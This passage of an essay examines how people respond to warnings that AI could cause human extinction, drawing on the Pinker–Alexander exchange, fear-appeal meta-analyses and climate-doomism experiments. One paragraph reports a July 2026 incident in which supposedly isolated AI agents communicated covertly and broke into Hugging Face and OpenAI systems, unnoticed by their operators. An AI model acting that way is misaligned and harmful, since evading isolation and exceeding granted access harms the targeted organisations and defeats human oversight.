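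Listeners can also believe one part of the warning and reject the rest. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the predictions of AI doomers have been wrong "nearly without exception". But Marcus complains that officials and investors did believe AI was about to become enormously powerful. He thinks that by spreading this belief, the warnings enriched the companies and made governments want the technology more.

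### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a psychologist who doubted AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, argued about this in 2026 with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate for money. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth, and they continued arguing in writing.

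Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, begins with the scenario's most lurid passage, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors. He then observes that the forecasters had named 2027 as the most likely year, which was about six weeks away. This is an effective way to make the forecast look foolish, especially since its title includes the year. But in the passage he quotes, the AI kills everyone in mid-2030, so what happens by the end of 2027 will test the scenario's early steps but can't refute its ending.

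Pinker also notes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Alexander is much less certain than Yudkowsky, but has still drawn a reply that treats his forecast as a doomsday prophecy. Giving a moderate probability evidently doesn't prevent this reaction when the speaker illustrates the forecast with a vivid story.

Alexander answered the open letter by accusing Pinker, in turn, of bad prediction. He wrote that at every stage since GPT-2, in 2019, Pinker had doubted that AI would become much more intelligent. In a 2022 discussion of simple problems that GPT-3 got wrong, such as adding one trophy to two, Alexander expected later models to solve them and Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could add the trophies, and later models could do far harder things. Alexander concluded that people should expect each generation to be better than the last,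 because nobody has a good argument for where the improvement will stop.

People who judge forecasters by their records should look at the sceptics' records too, and on this evidence Pinker's is poor. But Alexander's successful predictions were about what AI can do, and being right about arithmetic problems is little evidence about whether a much more capable AI would kill everyone. Pinker also phrased at least one of his failed predictions as a doubt ("I doubt it will improve exponentially"), so if listeners behave like the participants in the witness experiment, it will damage his credibility less than a confident mistake would have.

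### Valentine's stop loss

One attempt to hold the forecasters accountable came from within their own community. In June 2025 Valentine, a member of the LessWrong community since 2011, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that its members should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as it did in 2025. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction investors give in advance to sell a share if its price falls to a set level, because they may not think clearly later.

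Valentine did not deny that AI was dangerous, and he had ordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But his parents had lived through predictions that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that population would destroy civilisation, and met each new scare with "Yep. This again." He suspected that some of the fear on LessWrong came from old emotional pain that people were projecting onto the world, though he admitted this would be hard to prove or disprove. He also thought that frightening people into action, which he considered the community's main strategy for about two decades, makes sense when a house is on fire but leaves everyone exhausted and still trapped when the house is sinking slowly into quicksand.

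He foresaw that if the events in *AI 2027* didn't happen, people could excuse the forecasters by saying that the scenario had gone viral and changed the outcome. He therefore asked the forecasters to work out in advance what they would expect to see if the warnings had worked, and what they would expect if the warnings had been wrong.

The most common objection in the discussion under *consider chilling out in 2028* was that 2028 was a bad date to pick. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines expected the critical period between about 2032 and 2037, so a normal-looking 2028 would hardly count against them. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a doomer is right and that there is no danger at all. If the doomer gave an 80% chance of catastrophe before 2028 and none happens, the listener's confidence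 in the doomer should fall from 50% to 17%. If the doomer gave only a 10% chance, it should fall to 47%.

Another commenter replied that the public doesn't hear the average forecast. *AI 2027* had its own website and a YouTube video, and the longer timelines had nothing comparable. Habryka agreed that coverage favoured very short timelines, and expected many people to think that the whole field had confidently predicted them. One of the scenario's authors said that he had sincerely believed the timeline and had since lengthened it by about a year. But people who saw only the video won't know about the revision, and in 2028 they may reasonably conclude that the warning was a false alarm.

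### What the resemblance proves

Defenders answer that a forecast can resemble many false ones and still be true. The record of failed predictions is also biased, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. This doesn't apply to predictions of famine or collapse, which leave survivors. The people who make a forecast can likewise seem odd and still be right. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal accepts that many people in AI safety are odd but calls it silly to discount their claims for that reason.

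Still, the failed prophecies do justify some initial doubt. As a rough calculation, suppose somebody counts 48 failed predictions of the end of the world and uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, to give the next one a 2% chance, or odds of 1 to 49. Evidence about AI that is six times as likely if the warning is right as if it is wrong would raise that to 11%. To reach 99%, the evidence would have to be about 4,900 times as likely if the warning is right. The failed prophecies are therefore a serious difficulty for someone who claims near-certainty, but a small one for someone who, like Hubinger, says more than 10%.

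In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems. According to Singal, OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it. He thought the incident fitted the doomers' old argument that an AI needs no malice to do harm, since the agents were single-mindedly pursuing a task. It gave people who had thought such behaviour belonged in science fiction a good reason to take those who predicted it more seriously.

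The break-ins supported concern much more than certainty. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% and one who puts it at 99% would both have expected AI agents to do something like this, so the news doesn't show which of them is right. The news didn't convince everybody, either. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published after Coxon's resignation, the writer objected that his claims were nothing new and blamed the stir on an industry that had spent years building a myth of its own genius.

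### Telling dismissal from resignation

Someone who dismisses a warning and someone who resigns themselves to it may both do nothing, so a study that measures only action can't tell them apart. Feinberg and Willer's 21% fall in willingness to cut emissions could be either, taken alone. The rise in scepticism is what points to dismissal. Researchers need to ask several questions to separate the two:

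| Question | Dismissal | Resignation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger real? | Usually no | Yes |
| Do you trust the person warning you? | Often less than before | Often as much as before |
| Could anything you or others do reduce it? | Could be either | No |
| Have you done anything about it? | No | No |

Newspaper columns and comment threads are a poor substitute for such questions, since people who have quietly given up seldom write anything.

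The remedies for disbelief and despair can conflict. Better evidence of the danger, such as a careful account of the July break-ins, may persuade somebody who thought the warning was fantasy, but it gives somebody who already believes the warning another reason to despair. The believer needs something to do that might help. If Feinberg and Willer are right, offering people something to do could also make them less likely to dismiss the warning, because a solvable problem threatens their belief in a just world less. It would do little to persuade somebody who thinks the speaker is overconfident, and who would want to know how the speaker arrived at 99%.

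## What fear-appeal research shows about warnings without a remedy

Health campaigners have long disagreed about whether to frighten people, and whether fear helps unless people also learn how to protect themselves. Psychologists study this with fear appeals, messages that describe a threat to try to change people's attitudes or behaviour. Most of their experiments concern smoking, safer sex, driving or disease, so they are indirect evidence about AI. But there are more than a hundred experiments, and some tested the same frightening message with and without a remedy.

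### Controlling the danger or the fear

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described how people defend themselves against a message that makes them anxious. People may stop thinking about the subject, become hostile to the speaker, or avoid the message by forgetting it, losing interest or playing down the threat, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*. Janis came to see fear as a drive that people want to relieve. He thought they would follow a recommendation if they expected it to relieve their fear, and would otherwise probably ignore the danger, according to *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*. He also expected a very frightening message to persuade people less than a moderately frightening one.

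In 1970 Howard Leventhal distinguished two ways people respond to fear, sometimes at the same time. In danger control they try to reduce the threat, and in fear control they try to reduce the unpleasant feeling. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung in a leaflet can control the danger by quitting, or control the fear by throwing the leaflet away. Either response brings some relief, but throwing the leaflet away doesn't reduce the smoker's risk of disease.

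According to Ronald Rogers's 1975 protection motivation theory, people assess a threat before they act by judging how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. They also judge whether the recommended action would reduce the threat, which is called response efficacy. In 1983 Rogers added self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out the action. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) gives an example of each. Telling people that a vaccine is the most effective protection against tetanus is meant to raise response efficacy. Telling them that they can easily avoid a cyber-attack if they remember to log out is meant to raise self-efficacy.

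In his original theory, Rogers multiplied a threat's severity, its probability, and the chance that the recommended action would work, so a zero for any of them meant no motivation. Suppose somebody rates the severity of human extinction at 10 out of 10 and its probability at 0.99. If they give the recommended action a 50% chance of working, the product is about 5. If they give it a 1% chance, the product is about 0.1, and severity can't make up the difference because it is already at its maximum. Rogers later dropped the simple multiplication but kept the idea that a serious threat doesn't motivate people by itself.

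Kim Witte combined Leventhal's and Rogers's ideas in her 1992 extended parallel process model. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, she brought fear back into the theory after Rogers had concentrated on what people think. In her model, people first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge whether they can do anything effective about it. If they think they can, they control the danger by taking the advice. If not, they control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or getting angry at the speaker.

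Janis thought that too much fear was generally counterproductive, but Witte thought its effect depended on whether people trusted the remedy. In her model, more fear should produce more action in people who trust the remedy and more avoidance in people who don't. The warning that "survival is unattainable" fairly matches the model's worst message, which combines the greatest threat with the least hope of escaping it.

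One person can't halt AI development the way a smoker can quit. Explaining how people respond to warnings about AI therefore also requires the concept of collective efficacy, the belief that a group or a government, acting together, can reduce the threat. Someone may be able to do what a campaigner asks and still think it pointless, because they don't expect enough other people to do it.

### An AI warning in three versions

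Suppose a teacher hears a radio guest say that AI companies will probably build a system within fifteen years that kills everyone, and that nobody will stop them. If she thinks he is exaggerating, she will ignore the warning without becoming afraid. If she believes him, the threat could hardly be worse, since it includes her and her pupils. Because he has recommended no action for her to judge, Witte's model predicts that she will control her fear, perhaps by changing the station or deciding that he is a crank after all.

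In a second version, the guest says that an international treaty would prevent the disaster and asks listeners to write to their member of parliament. Writing a letter is easy, so the teacher's self-efficacy is high. But her response efficacy depends on whether she thinks a treaty would work and whether she thinks her letter would help to bring one about. She may well believe that a treaty would work but not that her letter would help. If she thinks that enough letters could move the government, she has a reason to write hers. This problem doesn't arise with a tetanus leaflet, because the vaccine protects a person whatever their neighbours do.

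The guest could also ask for the same letter but admit that governments will almost certainly not sign a treaty. Malo Bourgon said something similar in 2024, when he told MIRI's readers that the institute's policy efforts were very unlikely to save anyone. If the teacher thinks a treaty has a 5% chance of happening and a 90% chance of working if it does, then by her estimate it has a 4.5% chance of saving her. She now has something to do, but Witte's model predicts that she will react much as she did to the first version.

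The model is less useful for predicting whether people will dismiss a warning or resign themselves to it. The teacher could deny the threat, or she could fully believe the warning and go on teaching, without avoiding the subject or getting angry at anyone.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Researchers convert each result to an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, and then average these effects, usually giving larger studies more weight. Here, a positive *d* means that people moved towards what the message recommended. If *d* is 0.3 and scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 62% of those who didn't.

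Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that strong fear appeals persuaded people more than weak ones. Strong fear combined with high efficacy changed behaviour most, and strong fear with low efficacy produced the most defensive responses, as Witte's model had predicted. When Bigsby and Albarracín converted the results to *d*, information about response efficacy had an effect of 0.34 on intentions (24 studies) and 0.26 on behaviour (12 studies). The figures for self-efficacy were almost the same. They criticised the 2000 analysis for examining the combinations of fear and efficacy with ordinary statistical tests rather than ones designed for meta-analysis. That analysis also counted a message as high in efficacy if it included either kind of efficacy information.

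Peters, Ruiter and Kok's *Threatening communication* (2013) set much stricter conditions, including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and then measured what people did. In the six that qualified, a frightening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31. Bigsby and Albarracín also cite the paper's overall effect of fear on behaviour, 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

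Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, gathered as many experiments as they could, covering 127 articles with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.43 when the message included any statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it didn't. The results supported the weak hypothesis that fear appeals work less well without such a statement, and contradicted the strong hypothesis that fear appeals without one backfire.

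Bigsby and Albarracín then separated the two kinds of efficacy, and distinguished messages that leave efficacy out from messages that cast doubt on it. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes, and found an average effect of 0.31. The table compares their results with the earlier ones.

| Content of the frightening message | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval | Comparisons |
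|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues: some efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues: no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín: the action works | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.37 | 81 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín: nothing on whether it works | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.27 | 60 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín: the action may not work | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 | 17 |
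| Bigsby and Albarracín: the action is easy | 0.29 | 0.24 to 0.33 | 44 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín: nothing on how easy it is | 0.31 | 0.29 to 0.34 | 104 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín: the action is difficult | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 | 10 |

In both analyses, a frightening message had about half the effect when it gave no reason to think the remedy worked. Reassuring people that the action was easy added nothing measurable. If this holds for AI, MIRI's case that a treaty could work and that governments might sign one will matter more than its requests to write to politicians or pledge to march. But Bigsby and Albarracín warn that only one paper in their collection varied people's belief that they could act separately from their belief that acting would work. They also suggest that the attempts to strengthen the first belief may have been weaker.

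The two analyses are not independent evidence. Dolores Albarracín worked on both, and the later one reused 54% of the earlier one's samples, which partly explains why they agree.

### Silence about a remedy and denial of one

These averages don't settle what happens when people hear that nothing will work. A message can leave out response efficacy because everybody already knows the remedy. Most smokers who see a picture of a diseased lung know that quitting would help, even if the caption doesn't mention it. Bigsby and Albarracín quote Witte and Allen's view that people rely on past experience and earlier beliefs when a message doesn't address efficacy. Few people have experience preventing human extinction, so they have less to rely on when a speaker warns them about AI without offering a remedy.

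In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky went further and denied that an effective remedy existed. The nearest category in the table is the 17 comparisons in which researchers cast doubt on the recommended action. Those messages still had a positive effect, of 0.23, but the doubts were usually much milder than Yudkowsky's, so the result may not apply to warnings like his. In one experiment, participants read that "Even while using a condom, it is possible to become infected with HIV", which is true but still leaves condoms worth using. The 17 comparisons included only 1,311 people, and Bigsby and Albarracín say that more research is needed before anyone draws conclusions.

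Tannenbaum and colleagues list some experiments that tested a frightening message in both high-efficacy and low-efficacy versions, which makes the comparison cleaner. The table shows six of them. Each figure is the effect of the frightening message relative to its own comparison group.

| Subject of the message | People per version | Low or no efficacy (*d*) | High efficacy (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
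| Seeking help for bulimia | 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Threats to health | 42 | −0.55 | 0.64 |
| Using condoms | 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Breast self-examination | 55 | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Quitting smoking | 277 or 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Taking exercise | 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

In the first four experiments, the frightening message did worse than the comparison when efficacy was low, as the strong hypothesis predicts. The bulimia study measured whether people had sought help. Its high-efficacy version told participants that getting help would be easy, and its low-efficacy version told them it would probably be difficult to admit the problem to a stranger. But with 22 people, an effect of −0.60 has a 95% interval from roughly −1.4 to 0.3, so it could easily be due to chance. The other negative results in the table are also compatible with no effect. In the smoking study, which was by far the largest, the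 low-efficacy message had no effect.

The exercise study doesn't fit the theory well, and it suggests that leaving the remedy out of a warning doesn't always matter. People who received the frightening message with no efficacy information responded slightly more strongly than those who were also told that exercise works and that they could manage it. Perhaps the first group already knew both things.

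Bigsby and Albarracín made a more systematic comparison, using 19 results from experiments that varied the efficacy information in frightening messages. Including this information raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 compared with leaving it out or casting doubt on efficacy. That is more than four times the difference between 0.35 and 0.18 in their main analysis. The larger figure may be nearer the truth, because comparing two versions within one experiment holds the subject and the audience constant. But it comes from only 2,166 people, and researchers who vary efficacy on purpose probably make the contrast between their messages as sharp as they can.

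### Why the researchers disagree

In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), Kok and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support positive effects of fear appeals, and complained that even health psychologists kept promoting them. In a reply, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour*, John Malouff said that their argument rested on two claims. The first was that no convincing experiment showed that fear appeals change health behaviour in people without high self-efficacy, and the second was that smokers, the target of the best-known fear campaigns, have little confidence that they can quit. White and Albarracín (2018) replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, other critics accused Kok and colleagues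 of taking a one-sided view of the literature.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as an outcome. When a study measured more than one of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged them into a composite, though most studies measured only one. Suppose a leaflet has an effect of 0.5 on smokers' intention to quit and no effect on how many quit. The composite effect is 0.25, while counting only behaviour would give zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues defended the composite by arguing that the three measures tend to move together, but only 17 of their 248 samples included all three.

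One problem with this research is that people don't always act on their intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a more recent systematic review, covers 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

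The two sides also use different comparison groups. When Tannenbaum and colleagues had a choice, they preferred to compare the most frightening message with no message at all. That comparison is useful to a health ministry deciding whether to run a campaign. But if people who receive a leaflet with a frightening photograph and a helpline number do better than people who receive nothing, the helpline may be the reason. Peters and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately, which shows what fear adds when the remedy stays the same.

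Their strict criteria left only six small experiments, which can easily miss a modest effect. Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but acknowledged that their comparisons between kinds of message were correlational. Messages with efficacy statements may also differ in other ways, such as addressing problems that are easier to solve. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals changed behaviour when they stressed both the severity of the harm and the reader's likelihood of being affected. The interval for that effect ran from 0.24 to 0.63, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fear appeals do nothing.

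Both sides agree that fear appeals frighten people. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments on threatening messages for drivers and found a large effect on fear, a correlation of 0.64. Yet in the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, driving-safety messages had an average effect of only 0.11, with an interval that included zero. A large audience and a frightened interviewer, such as Yudkowsky had on Bankless, are therefore weak evidence that anyone will act.

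The papers disagree less about warnings without a remedy than their titles suggest. Both sides find that efficacy makes fear appeals work better, but they disagree about whether a frightening message without it does a little good or none. Tannenbaum and colleagues make a good case that leaving out an efficacy statement doesn't usually make health campaigns backfire. Their averages can still hide some harmful messages, because results varied between studies far more than chance would explain.

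Messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a tan, may have backfired slightly. Their average effect across 18 samples was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18, so there may well have been no effect. The finding is relevant to AI warnings because somebody who tells AI researchers that their work will kill everyone is asking many of them to give up a source of pride.

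### How far the results apply to AI

Both large meta-analyses define fear appeals in a way that excludes unconditional forecasts. Bigsby and Albarracín describe fear appeals as presenting a threat to people who don't carry out the recommended behaviour, and the 2015 meta-analysis defines them in nearly the same way. Both teams also measured success by how far people moved towards the recommendation. If a speaker says only that everyone will die, there is no recommendation, so an effect size can't be calculated. The research therefore applies more directly to MIRI's call for a treaty than to the Bankless interviews.

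Neither team describes an experiment in which participants were told that they would almost certainly die whatever anyone did. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that few studies try to lower efficacy because many researchers consider it unethical, so researchers may also be reluctant to run an experiment like this. The low-efficacy messages in these experiments described a particular action as hard or unreliable, and participants usually had other ways to protect themselves. Applying the results to near-certain extinction means extrapolating well beyond what the experiments tested.

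Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had used at least three levels of threat. The most frightening messages did no better than the moderate ones (difference −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24). They interpreted this as a ceiling, above which more fear neither helps nor hurts. If AI warnings have a similar ceiling, a speaker gains little persuasive force by moving from "this could kill everyone" to "this will almost certainly kill everyone". A ceiling would also count against Janis's idea that messages put people off merely by being very frightening.

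Researchers measured the outcome within a day of showing people the message in 194 of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded the delay, and they waited more than two weeks in only 27. A reader who felt energised the evening they finished the 2022 post but dropped their research a year later would count as a success in most of these studies. The opposite error is also possible, since someone might need a few months to recover from the news before starting to work on the problem.

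The recommended actions also differ. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.43 when they recommended something people need to do only once, such as getting a vaccination, and 0.21 when they recommended a behaviour people must repeat. Campaigning for a treaty or working on alignment takes repeated effort, often over many years. Most participants were young, with an average age of about 23, and university students made up the majority of the samples. An official deciding whether to support a treaty may respond differently, partly because officials have more power to bring one about.

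About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health, where people can usually do something to protect themselves. The closest match to AI is their small category of environmental and social problems, which people mostly have to solve together. Those messages had an effect of 0.06 across 11 comparisons, compared with 0.55 for messages about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated the effect of environmental and social messages at 0.24, from 13 samples, so the true size is uncertain. Neither team coded whether messages gave people reason to believe that collective action could work, which is probably what matters most for a threat that nobody can escape alone.

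## What climate research shows about fatalistic messages

Climate change resembles AI more closely than smoking or disease does, because it threatens everyone and one person can do very little about it. Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether saying it is too late does more harm than good. Psychologists have tested gloomy climate messages on tens of thousands of people, and in one experiment some participants read that nothing could be done.

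### The quarrel over doomism

Critics of hopeless climate messages call them "doomism" or "doomerism". The climate scientist Michael Mann has warned that they can demoralise the public into doing nothing, according to Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*. He has also argued that pessimistic messages may do as much harm as climate denial if they stop people from acting. *I have no future*, a comment in an academic journal, defines doomism as the belief that it is too late to address climate change and that apocalyptic breakdown is inevitable. By this definition, doomism is an unconditional forecast, like the 2022 post. But people also use the word for any grim account of what will happen if emissions continue, which is a conditional warning.

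Mann and his colleagues worry more about inaction than about disbelief. In their *Reply to Loh and Ren* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025), they point out that 73% of Americans and 86% of people worldwide believe that climate change is happening, but that many don't act on it. They think that mobilising these believers may achieve more than converting the roughly 14% of Americans who deny climate change. Expense or habit may do more than despair to stop believers from acting.

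By contrast, Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) argues that optimism doesn't always lead to action and that pessimism sometimes helps. It also says the emphasis on hope may explain why so many climate scientists keep their mainly grim views to themselves. If so, climate science has the problem Yudkowsky warned about, in which experts choose what to say for its effect on morale and the public can't tell what they really expect.

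### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues ran the largest test of gloomy climate messages in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). They asked experts to propose messages that might encourage climate action, chose 11, and compared them in one experiment with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Each participant received at random either one of the messages or, as a control, a passage from *Great Expectations*.

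Participants who received the "negative emotion" message first rated their feelings about climate change, such as hope, anxiety and helplessness. They then read, in an illustrated text, that climate change was happening faster than scientists had thought and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Afterwards, they rated their feelings again.

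The researchers then asked how far people agreed with statements such as "Climate change is a global emergency", how strongly they supported nine policies, including carbon taxes, and whether they would share a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, participants could plant real trees by doing a dull task. They searched pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

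| Outcome | Effect of the doom message compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | None on average |
| Support for climate policies | None on average, but lower among people with low to moderate belief |
| Willingness to share the tip | 12.1% higher (94% interval 9.8 to 14.6) |
| Trees planted | Fewer |

No other message raised sharing as much. The most effective message for belief described recent disasters in the participant's own region, and it raised belief by only 2.3 points out of 100. The most effective one for policy support asked participants to write a letter to a child who would read it decades later, and it raised support by 2.6 points. None of the 11 messages increased tree planting, so the doom message was being compared with weak alternatives.

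Participants in Vlasceanu and colleagues' study already believed strongly in climate change, scoring 85.7 out of 100 on average, which left little room for any message to raise their belief. The doom message reduced policy support among people who scored below about 65. This fits Feinberg and Willer's suggestion that dire warnings can put some people off, although Vlasceanu and colleagues grouped people by belief in climate change, not belief in a just world.

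Dominic Packer and Jay Van Bavel, two psychologists from the wider project, described the message as an example of doomerism. In Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), they called it the "absolute worst" of the 11 for motivating action. But the message said that terrible things were possible, not unavoidable. It resembles the warnings in MIRI's 2025 book more than the claim that survival is unattainable, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when people hear that it is too late.

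### Why people shared more and planted less

Sharing a tip takes a few seconds, and a frightened person has a good reason to do it, since other people may be able to help even if they can't. Packer and Van Bavel add that social media rewards negative posts. Planting eight trees, by contrast, means searching through 480 numbers. All the participants together planted 333,333 trees, which the researchers estimated would eventually absorb as much carbon dioxide each year as the energy use of 1,260 American homes emits. Someone who had just read about drowning cities could reasonably conclude that their eight trees would make no difference.

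Vlasceanu and colleagues thought the drop in planting might be due to a sense of futility or to the length of the messages. The messages that reduced planting took the longest to get through, and people who had already spent several minutes on a survey may not have wanted to spend more. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five other messages now appeared to increase planting. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive.

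The mix of messages that seemed to reduce planting also supports the time explanation. Only two of the four dwelt on the damage from climate change. The others were a flier inviting people to work together and the letter to a child, in which participants described their own efforts to protect the planet. Neither is gloomy, so futility is a poor explanation for their effect.

The researchers also considered whether people who had offered to share the tip then planted fewer trees because they felt they had done their part. This seems less likely, because people who were willing to share also planted more trees, whichever message they had received. But people who are keen to help tend to do more of both, so this correlation doesn't rule out that sharing made some of them less willing to plant.

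Newer evidence is more favorable to the doom message. *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reports some evidence that a similar message made people more willing to exert effort against climate change. The most consistent results came from bringing climate change closer to home and from presenting it as a threat to the country's way of life. The first of those approaches had reduced tree planting in the 63-country experiment. A message that raises willingness to work in one study and lowers the work done in another probably doesn't make people feel helpless in general, and the length of the survey may matter more than the message's tone.

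The doom message's effect on effort is therefore less certain than the headline result suggests. Its effect on sharing is clearer, and that effect helps explain how a despairing interview like the one on Bankless can reach a large audience. If people react to AI warnings as these participants reacted to climate warnings, the wide circulation of a warning is weak evidence that people support a halt.

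### An ending that says it is too late

Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues came closer to testing fatalism itself in *Optimistic vs. Pessimistic Endings in Climate Change Appeals*. They used the story of a 26-year-old beekeeper in North Carolina who explains that climate change is killing her bees, and changed only the ending. In the optimistic ending, young beekeepers promise to do something about it. The pessimistic ending warns that the world will be in very big trouble if people carry on "without doing something about climate change".

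In the first experiment, 200 Americans read the story. Those who read the pessimistic ending rated the risk from climate change at 5.66 on a scale from 0 to 7, against 5.20 for the optimistic ending, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the second, 449 people watched a video version in which only the last six seconds differed, and then read the ending. The pessimistic group again rated the risk higher, at 5.56 against 5.17, and this difference was significant. In both experiments, the pessimistic group also found the story more emotionally intense.

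The third experiment, with 1,115 people from a nationally representative American panel, added a fatalistic ending with the words "no matter what we do about climate change it's just too late". The rest of the story stayed the same, so comparing this ending with the pessimistic one directly tests an unconditional forecast against a conditional warning. Participants then rated their agreement with "I believe my actions have an influence on climate change" on a scale from 1 to 4.

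The endings made no significant difference to their answers. Judging from the statistics Morris and colleagues report, no two groups differed by more than about 0.05 points on the four-point scale. With about 370 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a difference much smaller than 0.2 points, but it should have detected any large loss of confidence caused by the fatalistic ending.

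Morris and colleagues interpreted the result more favourably to pessimism. Both pessimistic endings provoked stronger emotions than the optimistic one, and people who felt stronger emotions were more likely to think that their actions mattered. They calculated that the fatalistic ending, by provoking stronger emotions, raised people's belief in their own influence by about 0.10 points, and concluded that pessimistic endings increase that belief even when the message is fatalistic.

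This conclusion is too strong. The ending left people about as confident in their own influence as the others were, so if it raised this belief by 0.10 through emotion, it must have lowered it by about as much in some other way. The researchers also didn't assign people to feel strong emotions. The people most moved by a story about dying bees may already have thought that their actions mattered, in which case emotion didn't raise the belief at all.

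Surprisingly, readers who had just been told that it was too late still thought their actions had an influence. Perhaps they didn't believe it was too late. They had been hearing about climate change for a long time, and a beekeeper is not an obvious authority on whether the planet can recover. They also rated the fatalistic ending as only a little more negative than the pessimistic one. Readers were asked about the tone of the endings, not whether they accepted the claim, so the experiment can't distinguish people who rejected fatalism from people who accepted it and stayed confident. It also measured a belief rather than behavior.

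### How many people think it is too late

Despair seems to be more common in public argument than in private opinion. In July 2025 the Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki said in an interview that the fight against climate change was lost, which makes him comparable to Yudkowsky in 2022. *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?*, by Ross, reports a survey of 1,431 Canadians taken a few weeks later. Only 11–12% were doomers, which Ross called a large perception gap. The survey can't show how many people Suzuki persuaded, because it was taken only after the interview, but most Canadians evidently did not share his view.

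*Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* found a similar share of fatalistic people in England. The study grouped people aged 50 and over by their answers to several statements about climate risk. It found that 11.1% were aware of the risk but fatalistic, about twice the 5.8% who dismissed it. Most people were in neither group.

YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* reports that 61% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the worst effects were still avoidable with drastic changes. Many of the remaining Republicans presumably think such changes are unnecessary, which is closer to dismissal than to fatalism.

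People can also use fatalism as an argument against doing anything. The World Economic Forum (2023) described a study by academics in Britain, Ireland and the United States that found "it's too late" had become the dominant myth among climate sceptics over the previous ten years. Someone who has always opposed carbon taxes may find it convenient to say they would come too late to help. Their opposition came before the hopelessness, so a more hopeful message would not change their mind.

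### Constructive and complacent hope

Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues (2019), in *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, show why surveys need to ask what people are hopeful or doubtful about. In 2013 they asked Americans who accepted that global warming was happening what made them hopeful or doubtful that it could be reduced. Among those who answered, 17% said they weren't hopeful. The most common reason for doubt was that people didn't care enough (25%), and only 6% said it was too late.

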